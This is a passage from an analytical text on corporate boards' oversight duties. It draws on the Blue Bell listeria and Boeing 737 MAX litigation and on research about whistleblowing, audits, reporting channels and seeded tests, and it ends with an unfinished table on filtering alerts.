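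He then invited the directors to an optional call on November 23, the first time they had met since the crash. Management's talking points for the call explained MCAS and a planned software change, and they are the best evidence that the directors heard something useful in these months. But the shareholders' lawyer objected that the talking points were only a draft, and nobody took minutes, so the documents do not show what Muilenburg said.

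At the two-day board meeting in December, the agenda allotted five minutes to eight "watch items", one of which was the supply and factory trouble delaying deliveries of the 737 MAX. It allotted another five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. Muilenburg described the software change as a potential enhancement in his monthly summary for January, and he did not mention the crash in his February summary. On February 25, thirteen days before the second crash, the directors formally decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished, unless they later thought one appropriate.

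Zurn noted that Muilenburg chose when to send his updates and what they covered, and that nothing suggested the directors had asked for them or expected them to address safety. She concluded that reports made at management's discretion were not enough for a mission-critical risk. She let the shareholders pursue both a system claim and a red-flag claim, which rested on the allegation that the directors had ignored the first crash. The case later settled without a trial.

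Her opinion also shows how much a missing record can hurt a board. Boeing had handed over more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if they included no evidence helpful to the directors, none existed. Grossman's buyers draw a similar inference from a blank box.

### Why FAA certification could not fill the gap

Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the FAA's long review of the aircraft. Zurn rejected this. She found that they had followed the review to learn when they could start selling aeroplanes, and she agreed with Strine that meeting a regulator's minimum requirements does not show that a board is monitoring safety.

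The FAA also relied heavily on what Boeing told it about MCAS, whereas the FDA's inspectors could see a dripping pipe at Blue Bell for themselves. In 2014 Boeing sent the FAA an assessment of what would happen if the software failed. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could act at low speeds on the sensor reading alone, but did not update the assessment. In November 2016 its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, found MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator and texted a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He still kept urging the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, which it did in July 2017.

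A director who was reassured by the FAA's approval was therefore relying indirectly on Boeing's employees, because the FAA had no information of its own on this point. Before a board counts a regulator's approval as evidence, it should ask what the regulator examined for itself and what it accepted from the company.

### Which risks are mission-critical

Blue Bell was an easy case because it sold only ice cream, and contaminated ice cream could kill its customers and close the company. Boeing was larger and had four business segments, but commercial aircraft brought in about 62 per cent of its revenue in 2017. Zurn emphasised that outside regulators oversaw aircraft safety and that the public used the product widely.

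On September 2, 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss oversight claims in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, which concerned compliance at Teligent, a maker of generic drugs. A company like Teligent cannot keep selling medicines if it fails to satisfy the drug regulator, so its directors need to hear about compliance for the same reason that Blue Bell's needed to hear about listeria. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that the ruling bears on the obligations of officers, the company's senior managers, as well as those of directors. The defendants in the Boeing case had argued that Delaware did not recognise oversight claims against officers, and Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers on a different ground without settling the question. Whether officers can be liable matters for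 reporting because they usually choose what to pass on to the board, and if only directors can be liable, an officer who keeps bad news from them risks less than they do.

Most companies will find the line harder to draw. A conglomerate might have a dozen risks that could each kill someone, and after a disaster, the one that caused it will seem to have been central all along. Neither court gave a test that a board could apply beforehand to a long list of dangers. Both left the design of the system largely to the directors, and Zurn warned that the features missing at Blue Bell were not a "prescriptive list". Asking to see everything would not solve the problem, because directors would soon stop reading. Allen had already said in *Caremark* that the duty does not require detailed information about every aspect of a business.

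Directors can shorten the list by asking which failures would kill people or stop the company from trading, and setting fixed reporting rules for those alone. Managers would keep their discretion over the rest. This will leave gaps, but the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing would not have needed unusual foresight to put food safety and aircraft safety on the list.

### The Blue Bell trial

Marchand's case took another seven years to reach trial. A special committee of Blue Bell's board investigated, decided to pursue the claims on the company's behalf, and in 2024 returned them to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier. In December 2025 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery ruled that a $60 million settlement of a related suit had not ended the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). The trial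 before him ran from February to late March 2026. It was the first trial of oversight claims in that court to run to completion, and it gave witnesses a rare chance to contradict the complaint.

Blue Bell's vice-president of operations testified that Kruse had stopped the testing in 2011 and had put the possibly contaminated ice cream on sale, according to Bloomberg Law. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, had started testing finished products for pathogens because the US Army, an important customer, had complained about the level of coliform bacteria in its samples. Coliforms are usually harmless, but a high count can mean that a plant is not clean.

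Kollman had already testified about the incident at Kruse's criminal trial in 2022. He said that he had told Kruse about a positive listeria result, and that Kruse became angry and told him to stop the testing, according to the Texas radio station KWHI's *Blue Bell Employees Testify in Paul Kruse Trial* and DairyReporter's *Paul Kruse trial* (2022). Kruse's lawyer said Kruse was upset because the ice cream had already gone on sale, not because of the listeria, but the testimony in 2026 was that Kruse sent the products out after the finding. Kollman also recalled that Kruse preferred preventive cleaning to testing that could only react to a problem.

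There is some sense in that preference, because cleaning can stop contamination, while a test on finished ice cream can only find it. But without testing, neither a manager nor his board can show that the cleaning works. The employees who testified in 2022 had agreements protecting them from prosecution, which gave them a reason to please the prosecutors. Still, the central claim, that Kruse ended the testing after a worrying result, came up under oath in both trials. Kruse later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine.

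If the testimony is right, a rule that only required managers to send positive results to the board would have produced one report in 2011 and none after that, because the product tests had stopped. The rule would also have needed to require managers to report the cancellation of a safety test.

The directors argued that they had been attentive. Kruse described twice-weekly staff and production meetings, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an "open door" policy for managers with concerns, according to Bloomberg Law. Other current and former officials testified that the board met more often than most and that important food-safety information had been available before the outbreak.

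This evidence may help the directors show that they did not act in bad faith, but it is less convincing as evidence of a reporting system. The open door was Kruse's, so a worried manager who used it would have told the chief executive, not the board. The detailed minutes also weaken the defence, because if the secretary usually recorded the directors' discussions, the absence of listeria from the minutes is a good reason to think that they did not discuss it. Information that is merely available reaches only directors who know to ask for it. The shareholders' lawyers similarly argued that managers had too much authority to decide what was worth sharing.

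Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reported that during the trial Cook pressed Blue Bell's leaders on what they had known about the risk of a dangerous pathogen, when they had known it, and what they had done. He returned to the subject at a hearing in August. Blue Bell argued that high coliform counts in its plants had no connection with listeria. Cook asked why, in that case, the company had tested for pathogens in response to the Army's complaints about coliforms. KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell's Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* reported that he called this an "extraordinary tension in the evidence". The question matters for deciding what a board should see because, if coliforms were an early warning, managers had one years before the outbreak, from a customer with no reason to play down the problem.

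Marchand's estate puts the company's losses at $346 million, and the directors and officers could be personally liable for damages. Cook had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said in April that the directors would very probably win because bad faith is so hard to prove, although their testimony about the reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". The law professor Ann Lipton told Bloomberg Law before the trial that the court might use the case to explain what *Caremark* requires while setting the standard so high that it had "no real bite". A ruling could also address how a shareholder proves that better reporting would have prevented the harm, which the earlier opinions left open.

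Blue Bell's directors might have done little with a list of positive tests in 2014, because they deferred so much to Kruse. When they finally heard about the recall in February 2015, they left the response to management. A month later, after authorities had linked the ice cream to illnesses in Kansas, they passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his staff. In 2016 they voted to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, then reversed themselves when Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive.

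### When a board has the rule and still learns nothing

A board can have committees and regular reports and still not hear about a danger, as happened at AmSouth. Strine listed other suits that had failed because the shareholders had to concede that a reporting system existed. The court dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors, although customers had died, because the company had a procedure for reporting risks to its board. Another failed suit involved managers who had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims over the door plug that blew out of a Boeing jet in 2024, noting that Boeing had overhauled its safety oversight after the earlier crashes (Wachtell Lipton, 2026).

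A board can receive reports on safety without learning whether its products are safe, as happened at Boeing before the second 737 MAX crash. Its directors could point to presentations on "Environment, Health & Safety" and to slides that described safety as an "enduring value". On the day the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Muilenburg told the board that he had added safety measures to his monthly report for the first time. These measures were counts of lost working days, recordable injuries and near misses among Boeing's employees. They would have satisfied a rule requiring management to report on safety every month, but the directors would have learned nothing from them about whether MCAS could crash an aeroplane. Attendance was also a weakness. After the crashes the board set up a committee to study how Boeing designed and built its aircraft, and one director was the only board member present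 at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions.

The objection is right about rules that name only a subject. If the agenda just says "food safety", managers can satisfy it by reporting that "the audit went well". A better rule names the documents the board must receive. Blue Bell's board could have required every laboratory report positive for listeria, every inspector's list of violations in the inspector's own words, and counts of the tests that managers had scheduled, carried out and cancelled. There were only fifteen positive reports in 2013 and 2014 combined, so they would not have been a burden. Managers would have found it much harder to tell the directors that the plants were in good condition while sending them those documents.

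This works less well at Boeing, where thousands of engineering decisions affect safety and somebody must choose which ones the directors see. A rule might have required managers to report every safety-critical system that depended on one sensor. It would have missed MCAS, because Boeing had concluded that MCAS was not safety-critical. Such a rule would have stopped managers from withholding reportable items but still let them decide which items were reportable. Boeing's conclusion about MCAS was also poorly supported, since its analysts found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to identify and respond to it, but assumed that pilots would react within four.

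Boeing's annual risk ranking had the same flaw. Business units and departments submitted risks, the audit committee reviewed the top ones, and the directors then discussed what management was doing about them. The process was regular and compulsory, but it concentrated on production and finance, so the directors could go through the whole list without seeing the risk that mattered most.

A board can reduce this problem by requiring reports on events whose definition does not depend on how dangerous managers think they are. One such event at Boeing might have been any change to flight-control software after the company sent its safety assessment to the FAA. An engineer could have applied that rule to MCAS without deciding whether the change was serious, and the directors would have learned from the report that the FAA was working from an out-of-date description. Even if they did not understand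 the software, they could have asked whether anyone had told the FAA.

Directors can also have someone recheck a random sample of the items that managers rated as minor. Muilenburg came to a similar view in 2019, when he wrote to senior colleagues that Boeing needed to test the items it had rated below the highest level of hazard, to make sure the right people knew about them.

A reporting rule doesn't help if the evidence is destroyed before the rule applies to it. KWHI reported that Stacy Eckert, a Blue Bell employee, said at Kruse's criminal trial that she had shredded the paper copies of the positive listeria test from 2011 and deleted the electronic one. A rule could have required managers to send that result to the board, but the directors would have learned of it for certain only if the laboratory had also sent a copy to someone outside the managers' control.

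## Information routes that bypass management

A laboratory that sends its results to a director as well as to the plant manager gives the board an *independent channel*, a route for information to reach the overseer without passing through the agent being overseen. Hotlines, auditors, customers and regulators can also provide one. But most of these routes pass through management at some point, often at the last step, so a board that only counts its channels will overestimate how well informed it is.

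### What a second channel adds

Suppose a company's hotline and its internal audit department each miss 30 per cent of serious problems. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the auditors miss 30 per cent of the problems the hotline missed, so the board hears nothing about 9 per cent of all serious problems (30% × 30%).

Now suppose one manager can block both. He decides which hotline complaints deserve an investigation, and he controls what the auditors see at his plant. In 20 per cent of cases he stops both channels. The other 10 points of each channel's failures are bad luck, and they fall among the 80 per cent of problems he leaves alone. Within that group each channel misses 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent. The share that both miss is

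20% + 80% × 12.5% × 12.5% = 21.25%

Each channel is exactly as good as it was before, but the pair misses more than twice as much. A third channel that the same manager can block hardly helps:

| Channels, each missing 30% | All miss, if failures are unrelated | All miss, if one manager blocks every channel in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |

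However many channels of this kind the company adds, the board will still miss at least 20 per cent of problems. A channel that the manager cannot block helps more, even if it is much weaker. If customers complain to the board about only 40 per cent of problems, but do so whether or not the manager is hiding them, the share that everyone misses falls from 21.3 to 12.8 per cent. A board should therefore ask who could block a channel before asking how much it catches.

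Safeguards can share a cause of failure even when no manager is dishonest. In September 2023 workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed four bolts to open a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, so that others could repair rivets. Nobody put the bolts back. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) recounts that the staff who closed the plug made no record of the removal and carried out no quality inspection. ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9* explains that quality control never inspected the work because nobody had documented it. Boeing seemed to have two safeguards, but the inspection depended on the record. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal investigation, called this "a single point of failure", according to Michigan Public (2025).

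Fear can also keep information out of several channels at once. An employee too frightened of a supervisor to call the hotline will probably not be frank with an auditor either.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) is the best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. After dropping suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, they had 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They then read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had started the exposure, which was not always the person the press had credited. For Enron, they named the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower.

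The company itself revealed about 30 per cent of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152. Of these, employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry-specific regulators 13 per cent each, and outside auditors about 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that polices securities fraud, exposed only 7 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent.

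Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by the effort it takes to find evidence. Employees and industry regulators come across it in their ordinary work, while a lawyer or an SEC official has to go looking for it. The Allis-Chalmers directors learned of price-fixing because a customer had noticed that the bids it received were identical, which it could see without investigating anybody.

In a larger survey, tips played an even bigger role. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent, and management review 13 per cent. Outside auditors found at most 3 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent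 and suppliers 11 per cent.

The two studies cover different kinds of fraud, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. The ACFE's cases are frauds that people commit against their own employer, such as false invoices and stolen stock. Most of the investigators worked in-house, so the sample probably leans towards cases that companies found for themselves. The other study covers frauds big enough to provoke a shareholder lawsuit. Neither study would include a food-safety failure like Blue Bell's listeria contamination.

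The ACFE survey also suggests that a bypass is most needed for frauds by owners and executives. These lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Rank probably explains some of the difference, because a senior person can steal more and has more power over the people who might notice. Even after somebody had discovered a fraud, the news often reached management but not the board. Investigators said the company had alerted management in 64 per cent of cases and the board in 25 per cent.

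### How hotlines work and where they fail

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required American public companies to have a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Typically, an employee calls a hotline or fills in a web form, and an outside firm often runs these services. The operator records the allegation and sends it to the department that seems best suited to handle it, such as legal or human resources. Someone there investigates, and the audit committee may see a summary.

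In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested the early steps by sending nearly 250 companies four enquiries about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced. About 10 per cent did not answer in time.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes some of these obstacles. At one company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company accepted anonymous emails only from identifiable company accounts. Thirteen per cent of companies openly discouraged anonymity, and this was more common among companies whose characteristics predicted weak financial controls.

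The answers varied as well. In the bribery enquiry, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and the writer worried that he might later influence a zoning decision affecting the company. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

Soltes could see whether a company replied but not whether it would have investigated. He framed his messages as questions, partly to avoid sending companies on expensive searches for invented wrongdoing, and he did not respond when they asked for more. A company could therefore pass his test without acting on the reports its hotline receives. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT whose team found more than seven hotline calls about a single theft scheme, going back two years, that nobody had properly investigated. The manager put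 the loss at more than $100,000 and thought acting on the first call might have kept it to $7,000.

Soltes also reports that 83 per cent of the people who took allegations to the SEC's whistleblower programme had already raised them inside the company. This suggests that many of the external reports that boards dread began as internal reports that their companies could have dealt with. It does not mean that companies ignore 83 per cent of internal reports, since an employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to go to the SEC.

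Hotlines are also less independent than they look. In a survey described in the IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, 84 per cent of organisations had insiders helping to run theirs, 41 per cent ran it entirely in-house, and only 11 per cent left it wholly to an outside party. An outside operator can protect a caller's identity, but if it sends the report to the chief executive's staff, the report bypasses only the caller's supervisor. A board can fix this fairly cheaply by having the operator send any allegation about a senior officer straight to the director who chairs the audit committee.

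Many employees never use a hotline. Among those in the ACFE's cases who reported to a person instead of through a formal system, the largest group, 32 per cent, went to their direct supervisor. That is sensible when the supervisor is honest, but a dishonest supervisor has the most reason to bury the complaint and is the first to learn of it.

### Retaliation

Employees who blow the whistle can suffer badly for it. In 45 per cent of the employee cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82 per cent alleged they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered because of what they reported. Many told journalists they would not do it again.

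These are allegations, and some of the accusers may have been wrong about why they lost their jobs. The sample also had only about 26 employee cases. On the other hand, it contains only people who decided speaking up was worth the risk. Colleagues who expected worse treatment presumably kept quiet, and no study of whistleblowers can include them.

The researchers found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had led more employees to come forward. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers.

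### Why fewer reports may be bad news

Directors who receive a count of hotline reports have to decide whether a high number is good or bad. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, a hotline operator. More than half of the reports concerned human resources, about 8 per cent workplace safety, and only 0.7 per cent accounting, the subject for which the law had required hotlines.

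Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements, the opposite of what we would expect if reports simply reflected wrongdoing. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an early version of the research, which covered over 900 companies. A company one standard deviation above another in its use of the reporting system had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

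The likely explanation is that managers who hear about trouble early can deal with it before anyone sues. But the study can't establish this, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Consistent with this, companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since a company that learns of a problem early might use the time to hide it. Still, the study is evidence against treating a large number of reports as a bad sign in itself.

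NAVEX Global (2018) described leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no hotline reports, which they could easily achieve by not telling employees that the hotline existed.

The number of reports depends on both the number of problems and the chance that someone who sees one will report it. Suppose employees notice 1,000 problems in a year and report a fifth of them, so the board sees 200 reports. The next year it sees 150. The board cannot tell from the drop alone whether problems fell to 750, employees became more cautious and reported only 15 per cent of the same 1,000, or problems rose to 1,500 while the reporting rate halved to 10 per cent.

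Boeing's directors received a chart of this kind. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the company set up Speak Up, a programme for employees to report unsafe practices confidentially. Zurn notes that in December 2023 management told the board's safety committee that Speak Up had received fewer reports than in 2022. The door plug blew out a month later. Her opinion does not connect the two events, but there were other reasons not to be reassured by the drop in reports. An expert panel for the FAA, drawing on more than 250 interviews, heard employees question whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. According to Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, the company has since worked on the programme's confidentiality and on telling employees what became of their reports.

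A board can tell the two explanations apart by estimating the reporting rate with an anonymous survey. The survey asks a random sample of employees whether they saw a safety problem in the past year and, if so, whether they reported it. If the share who saw a problem is steady but the share who reported one has dropped, the fall in reports is bad news, because more employees are keeping quiet about problems they see. Some frightened employees will not trust the survey either, so the reporting rate it gives is probably too high.

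### Auditors inside and outside the company

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's rules and controls work. To make them useful to directors, companies commonly have the head of internal audit report to the board's audit committee, which approves the audit plan and has a say in hiring and dismissing the head. Managers may still handle the department's budget and pay. The reporting line matters most when managers want to stop an audit. According to trial testimony, Blue Bell's chief executive could tell his quality control manager to end a programme of tests. He could not so easily have ended an audit that the directors had ordered, because they would have expected a result.

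The reporting line lets auditors reach the board but doesn't help them choose what to examine. Boeing's internal auditors found weaknesses in how the company tracked its tools, and the directors learned of them. This was a safety matter, because workers can leave tools inside an aircraft, but Zurn found that the shareholders had not connected these weaknesses to the missing bolts.

Auditors can also miss the same things as the managers they check if both rely on the same documents. In 39 per cent of the ACFE's cases the culprits had forged paper documents, and in 28 per cent they had created false electronic ones. An auditor who counts the tools, rather than reading the tool log, has a source of information that doesn't depend on what somebody wrote down.

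Outside auditors work for a separate accounting firm, which gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. They look more independent than the company's own staff but have a narrower task. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one large accounting firm, who described an audit as confirming that the statements are accurate based on information the company provides. That may help explain why Price Waterhouse saw no material weakness in Caremark's controls.

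Auditors who expose a client's fraud also risk losing the client. Half of those who brought a fraud to light lost the client at around the same time, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way. Among large companies generally, the figure was 5 per cent. In 91 per cent of the changes that followed an auditor's disclosure, the company rather than the auditor made the decision. However, the comparison rests on only about sixteen auditors who exposed a fraud.

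Stronger duties may help. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the standard, because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed after the Enron scandal, which must have frightened other auditors.

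### Customers and regulators

Customers are a good independent source because they have little reason to protect a supplier's managers and can often test the product themselves, as the US Army did with Blue Bell's ice cream. But they seldom know what caused a problem, and they usually complain to the people who sold them the product. The Army's complaints went to Blue Bell's staff, so managers could choose whether to tell the board. Directors could ask the company's largest customers to copy the board on serious safety complaints, or could call a few of those customers each year.

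Regulators have legal powers that customers lack, and they can use evidence they were not looking for. Dyck and colleagues cite the drug company Schein Pharmaceutical, where an industry regulator uncovered a securities fraud while using its powers for an unrelated purpose. This may partly explain why industry regulators exposed almost twice as many frauds as the SEC.

A regulator can fail as a source of information even when its inspectors visit often. The FAA audits Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the audits had no clear standards for what they covered. The agency routinely threw away inspection records after five years and did not always use past findings to plan new inspections. Such an agency may treat a recurring fault as new each time.

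The FAA also delegates some of its certification work to Boeing employees. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and they work alongside Boeing managers. The reports to Boeing's directors disclosed allegations that the company had interfered with these employees and retaliated against them. If a manager can pressure both the company's own inspectors and the regulator's delegates, the board has the problem in the right-hand column of the table above.

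### The frauds that nobody finds

The studies of detection are seriously limited because they cover only frauds that somebody discovered. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the ACFE's cases, but if only a third of such frauds ever came to light, tips would have exposed about one in seven of all such frauds. A company may also stop a fraud before any outsider hears of it, and Dyck and colleagues warn that their data therefore greatly understate what boards and internal controls achieve.

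The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. All of its clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, examined the clients' books closely. Nothing the companies had done that year prompted the extra scrutiny. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that about three times as much fraud came to light among them as among other companies.

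If former Andersen clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, other companies' frauds normally have a one-in-three chance of being exposed. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent, the normal chance is about 27 per cent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, therefore call their figure for undetected fraud a lower bound. They estimate that 10 per cent of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The one-in-three figure is approximate, with results ranging from 29 to 52 per cent for different kinds of misconduct, and it would be wrong if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients.

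No single board can repeat this experiment, but directors might try to estimate what they are missing by comparing two channels, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. If the auditors independently find most of the problems reported to the hotline, probably few remain undiscovered.

This method fails when the same cause can block both channels. In the earlier example, the manager blocks both in 20 per cent of cases. If there are 100 problems, the hotline and the auditors each find 70, and about 61 of these are the same. The directors see that the auditors found 61 of the hotline's 70, or about 87 per cent, and conclude that there were about 80 problems in all. The two channels together found 79, so the directors think they have missed one problem when they have missed 21.

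### Planting faults to measure a check

In a *seeded test*, someone plants a known number of faults to measure how many a check misses. Workers building an aircraft sometimes leave rags, tools or metal scraps inside it, and this debris can damage it later. Under a programme called Gold Coin, Boeing hid such objects on aircraft for inspectors to find. Zurn quotes a June 2022 report to the board's safety committee that listed the programme's expansion among the successful steps against debris.

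Suppose a company plants 20 objects and its inspectors find 14. The natural estimate is that they find 70 per cent of debris, but with only 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 per cent. A board that wants a more precise estimate needs more trials. If the inspectors found 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63 to 76 per cent.

The board can use the result to estimate how much debris remains. If inspectors also found 35 real objects in the same period, and they find 70 per cent of the objects present, then there were about 50 real objects and they missed about 15. At the ends of the interval for the smaller test, the number missed could be as low as 6 or as high as 38. Even that wide range is more useful than the count of 35 alone, which could mean that the aircraft were dirty or that the inspectors were good.

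This method works only if the inspectors cannot tell planted objects from real ones. Suppose they recognise half of the 20 planted objects, perhaps because the tester always uses the same kind of bolt. They find all 10 of those but only 4 of the other 10, which again makes 14. The measured rate is still 70 per cent, but they find only 40 per cent of real debris, so they have missed about 52 real objects instead of the estimated 15. Planting more objects of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

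The tester should therefore copy real faults that inspectors have found, vary where and when to plant them, and keep the schedule from the inspectors and their managers. The tester also needs to list every planted object and must remove any that nobody found, since a forgotten one is real debris. As a partial safeguard against inspectors recognizing the tests, the tester can compare how they behave on test days and ordinary days. If they search longer when something is planted, somebody has probably told them.

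A seeded test also measures only the kind of fault that the tester plants. Inspectors who found every hidden rag could still have missed the door plug, because nobody asked them to inspect it. To test that weakness, Boeing would have had to start before the inspection stage, for instance by deliberately leaving a repair on a training airframe unrecorded and checking whether it ever led to an inspection.

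Soltes's enquiries were seeded tests of hotlines, and he suggests that prosecutors could run similar ones before giving a company credit for its compliance programme. A director could do the same by arranging for someone to submit a test concern from each plant every few months and timing how long it takes to reach the audit committee. This would reveal a broken telephone line or a manager who holds back complaints. It would not show whether a frightened employee would make the call, because the person making the test call faces no risk.

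## Telling a warning from routine bad news

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors heard very little about whether its aeroplanes were safe. By 2023 safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of one of the company's jets at 15,000 feet. A board whose reporting system works will receive a lot of bad news, most of which managers can deal with. The directors have to work out which problems require them to step in.

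### What Boeing's board received after the crashes

The settlement of the shareholders' suit over the crashes set out a new structure. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, split the jobs of chief executive and chairman, and undertook to have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, according to Zurn, who decided the suit over the door plug in August 2026. Managers sent it four main kinds of report:

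- Risk registers tracked known safety and quality problems, such as debris left in aircraft, and the efforts to fix them.
- Incident reports covered recent events involving Boeing aircraft and their likely causes. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant events within 24 hours, or as soon as was reasonably practicable.
- Progress reports covered the company's safety management system, including the Speak Up programme.
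- "Special attention" reports covered matters such as rework, which means repairing earlier mistakes.

The board's audit committee also received a yearly report on the main legal risks.

These reports contained plenty of bad news. Boeing had lost experienced workers in the pandemic, and managers described the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70 per cent of each 737 MAX, was delivering defective parts. Debris in aircraft exceeded Boeing's own control limit. Employees were "stamping" production steps, or certifying them as complete, when the steps did not meet the requirements.

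Before the door-plug accident, workers had opened the plug to reach faulty rivets from Spirit, though nobody on the job that day had experience of opening one. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more over the following week. The FAA then audited the company and alleged 97 breaches of its rules.

Boeing shareholders sued, claiming that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. They used 95 pages of their complaint to go through three years of board reports, which they could do only because the company's managers had reported so much and kept the documents.

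### The legal test for a red flag

Zurn dismissed the suit. Under the test she applied, a report is a red flag only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The directors actually saw it.
- It showed them that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm.
- The need to act was so clear that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty.
- The misconduct it pointed to was similar to what later caused the harm.

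She treated the reports on staffing, defective supplies and work done out of sequence as business risk. Delaware judges give directors wide freedom to take lawful risks, partly because a judge looking back can seldom tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. Directors have no freedom to break the law. This distinction makes sense for deciding who should pay damages, but it is less useful for predicting accidents, because a business problem such as an inexperienced workforce can lead to a legal violation when someone forgets a step that the regulations require.

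Reports on debris, unapproved parts and poor control of tools did concern compliance, but Zurn found the shareholders had not shown that any of these problems contributed to the blowout.

The reports on stamping were harder to dismiss. Managers told the audit committee in 2023 that the rate of violations had been "steady" since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". They blamed confusion among employees and described more training and better monitoring. Zurn concluded that managers were working on the problem and had not told directors that the board needed to act. She called the warnings in the complaint "yellow flags".

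The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets the factories could not meet safely. They compared Boeing with the mining company Massey, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted safety laws to save money. But Boeing had often slowed down. It paused 737 production three times in 2022, and its target date for building 38 a month slipped from the end of the year to mid-2023. Zurn took the delays as evidence of good faith. The delays also suggest that at least some of the bad news affected what the company did.

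### Why more alerts can hide a disaster

Boeing's lawyers argued in the defendants' brief that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn quoted the line with approval. It is one side's argument, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a board receives 1,000 reports in a year and 5 of them signal a coming disaster. A member of staff or a computer program filters them, catching 90 per cent of the real warnings and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the other reports. The directors will get about 104 alerts, of which 4 or 5 are real.

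Roughly 96 per cent of the filter's alerts are false, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless reports far outnumber dangerous ones. If the directors have time to investigate 20 alerts and choose them at random, they will find fewer than one real warning on average. They will also learn from experience that most alerts are false.

| How the board filters 1,000 reports | Real warnings flagged, out of 5 | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
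|---|---|---|---|
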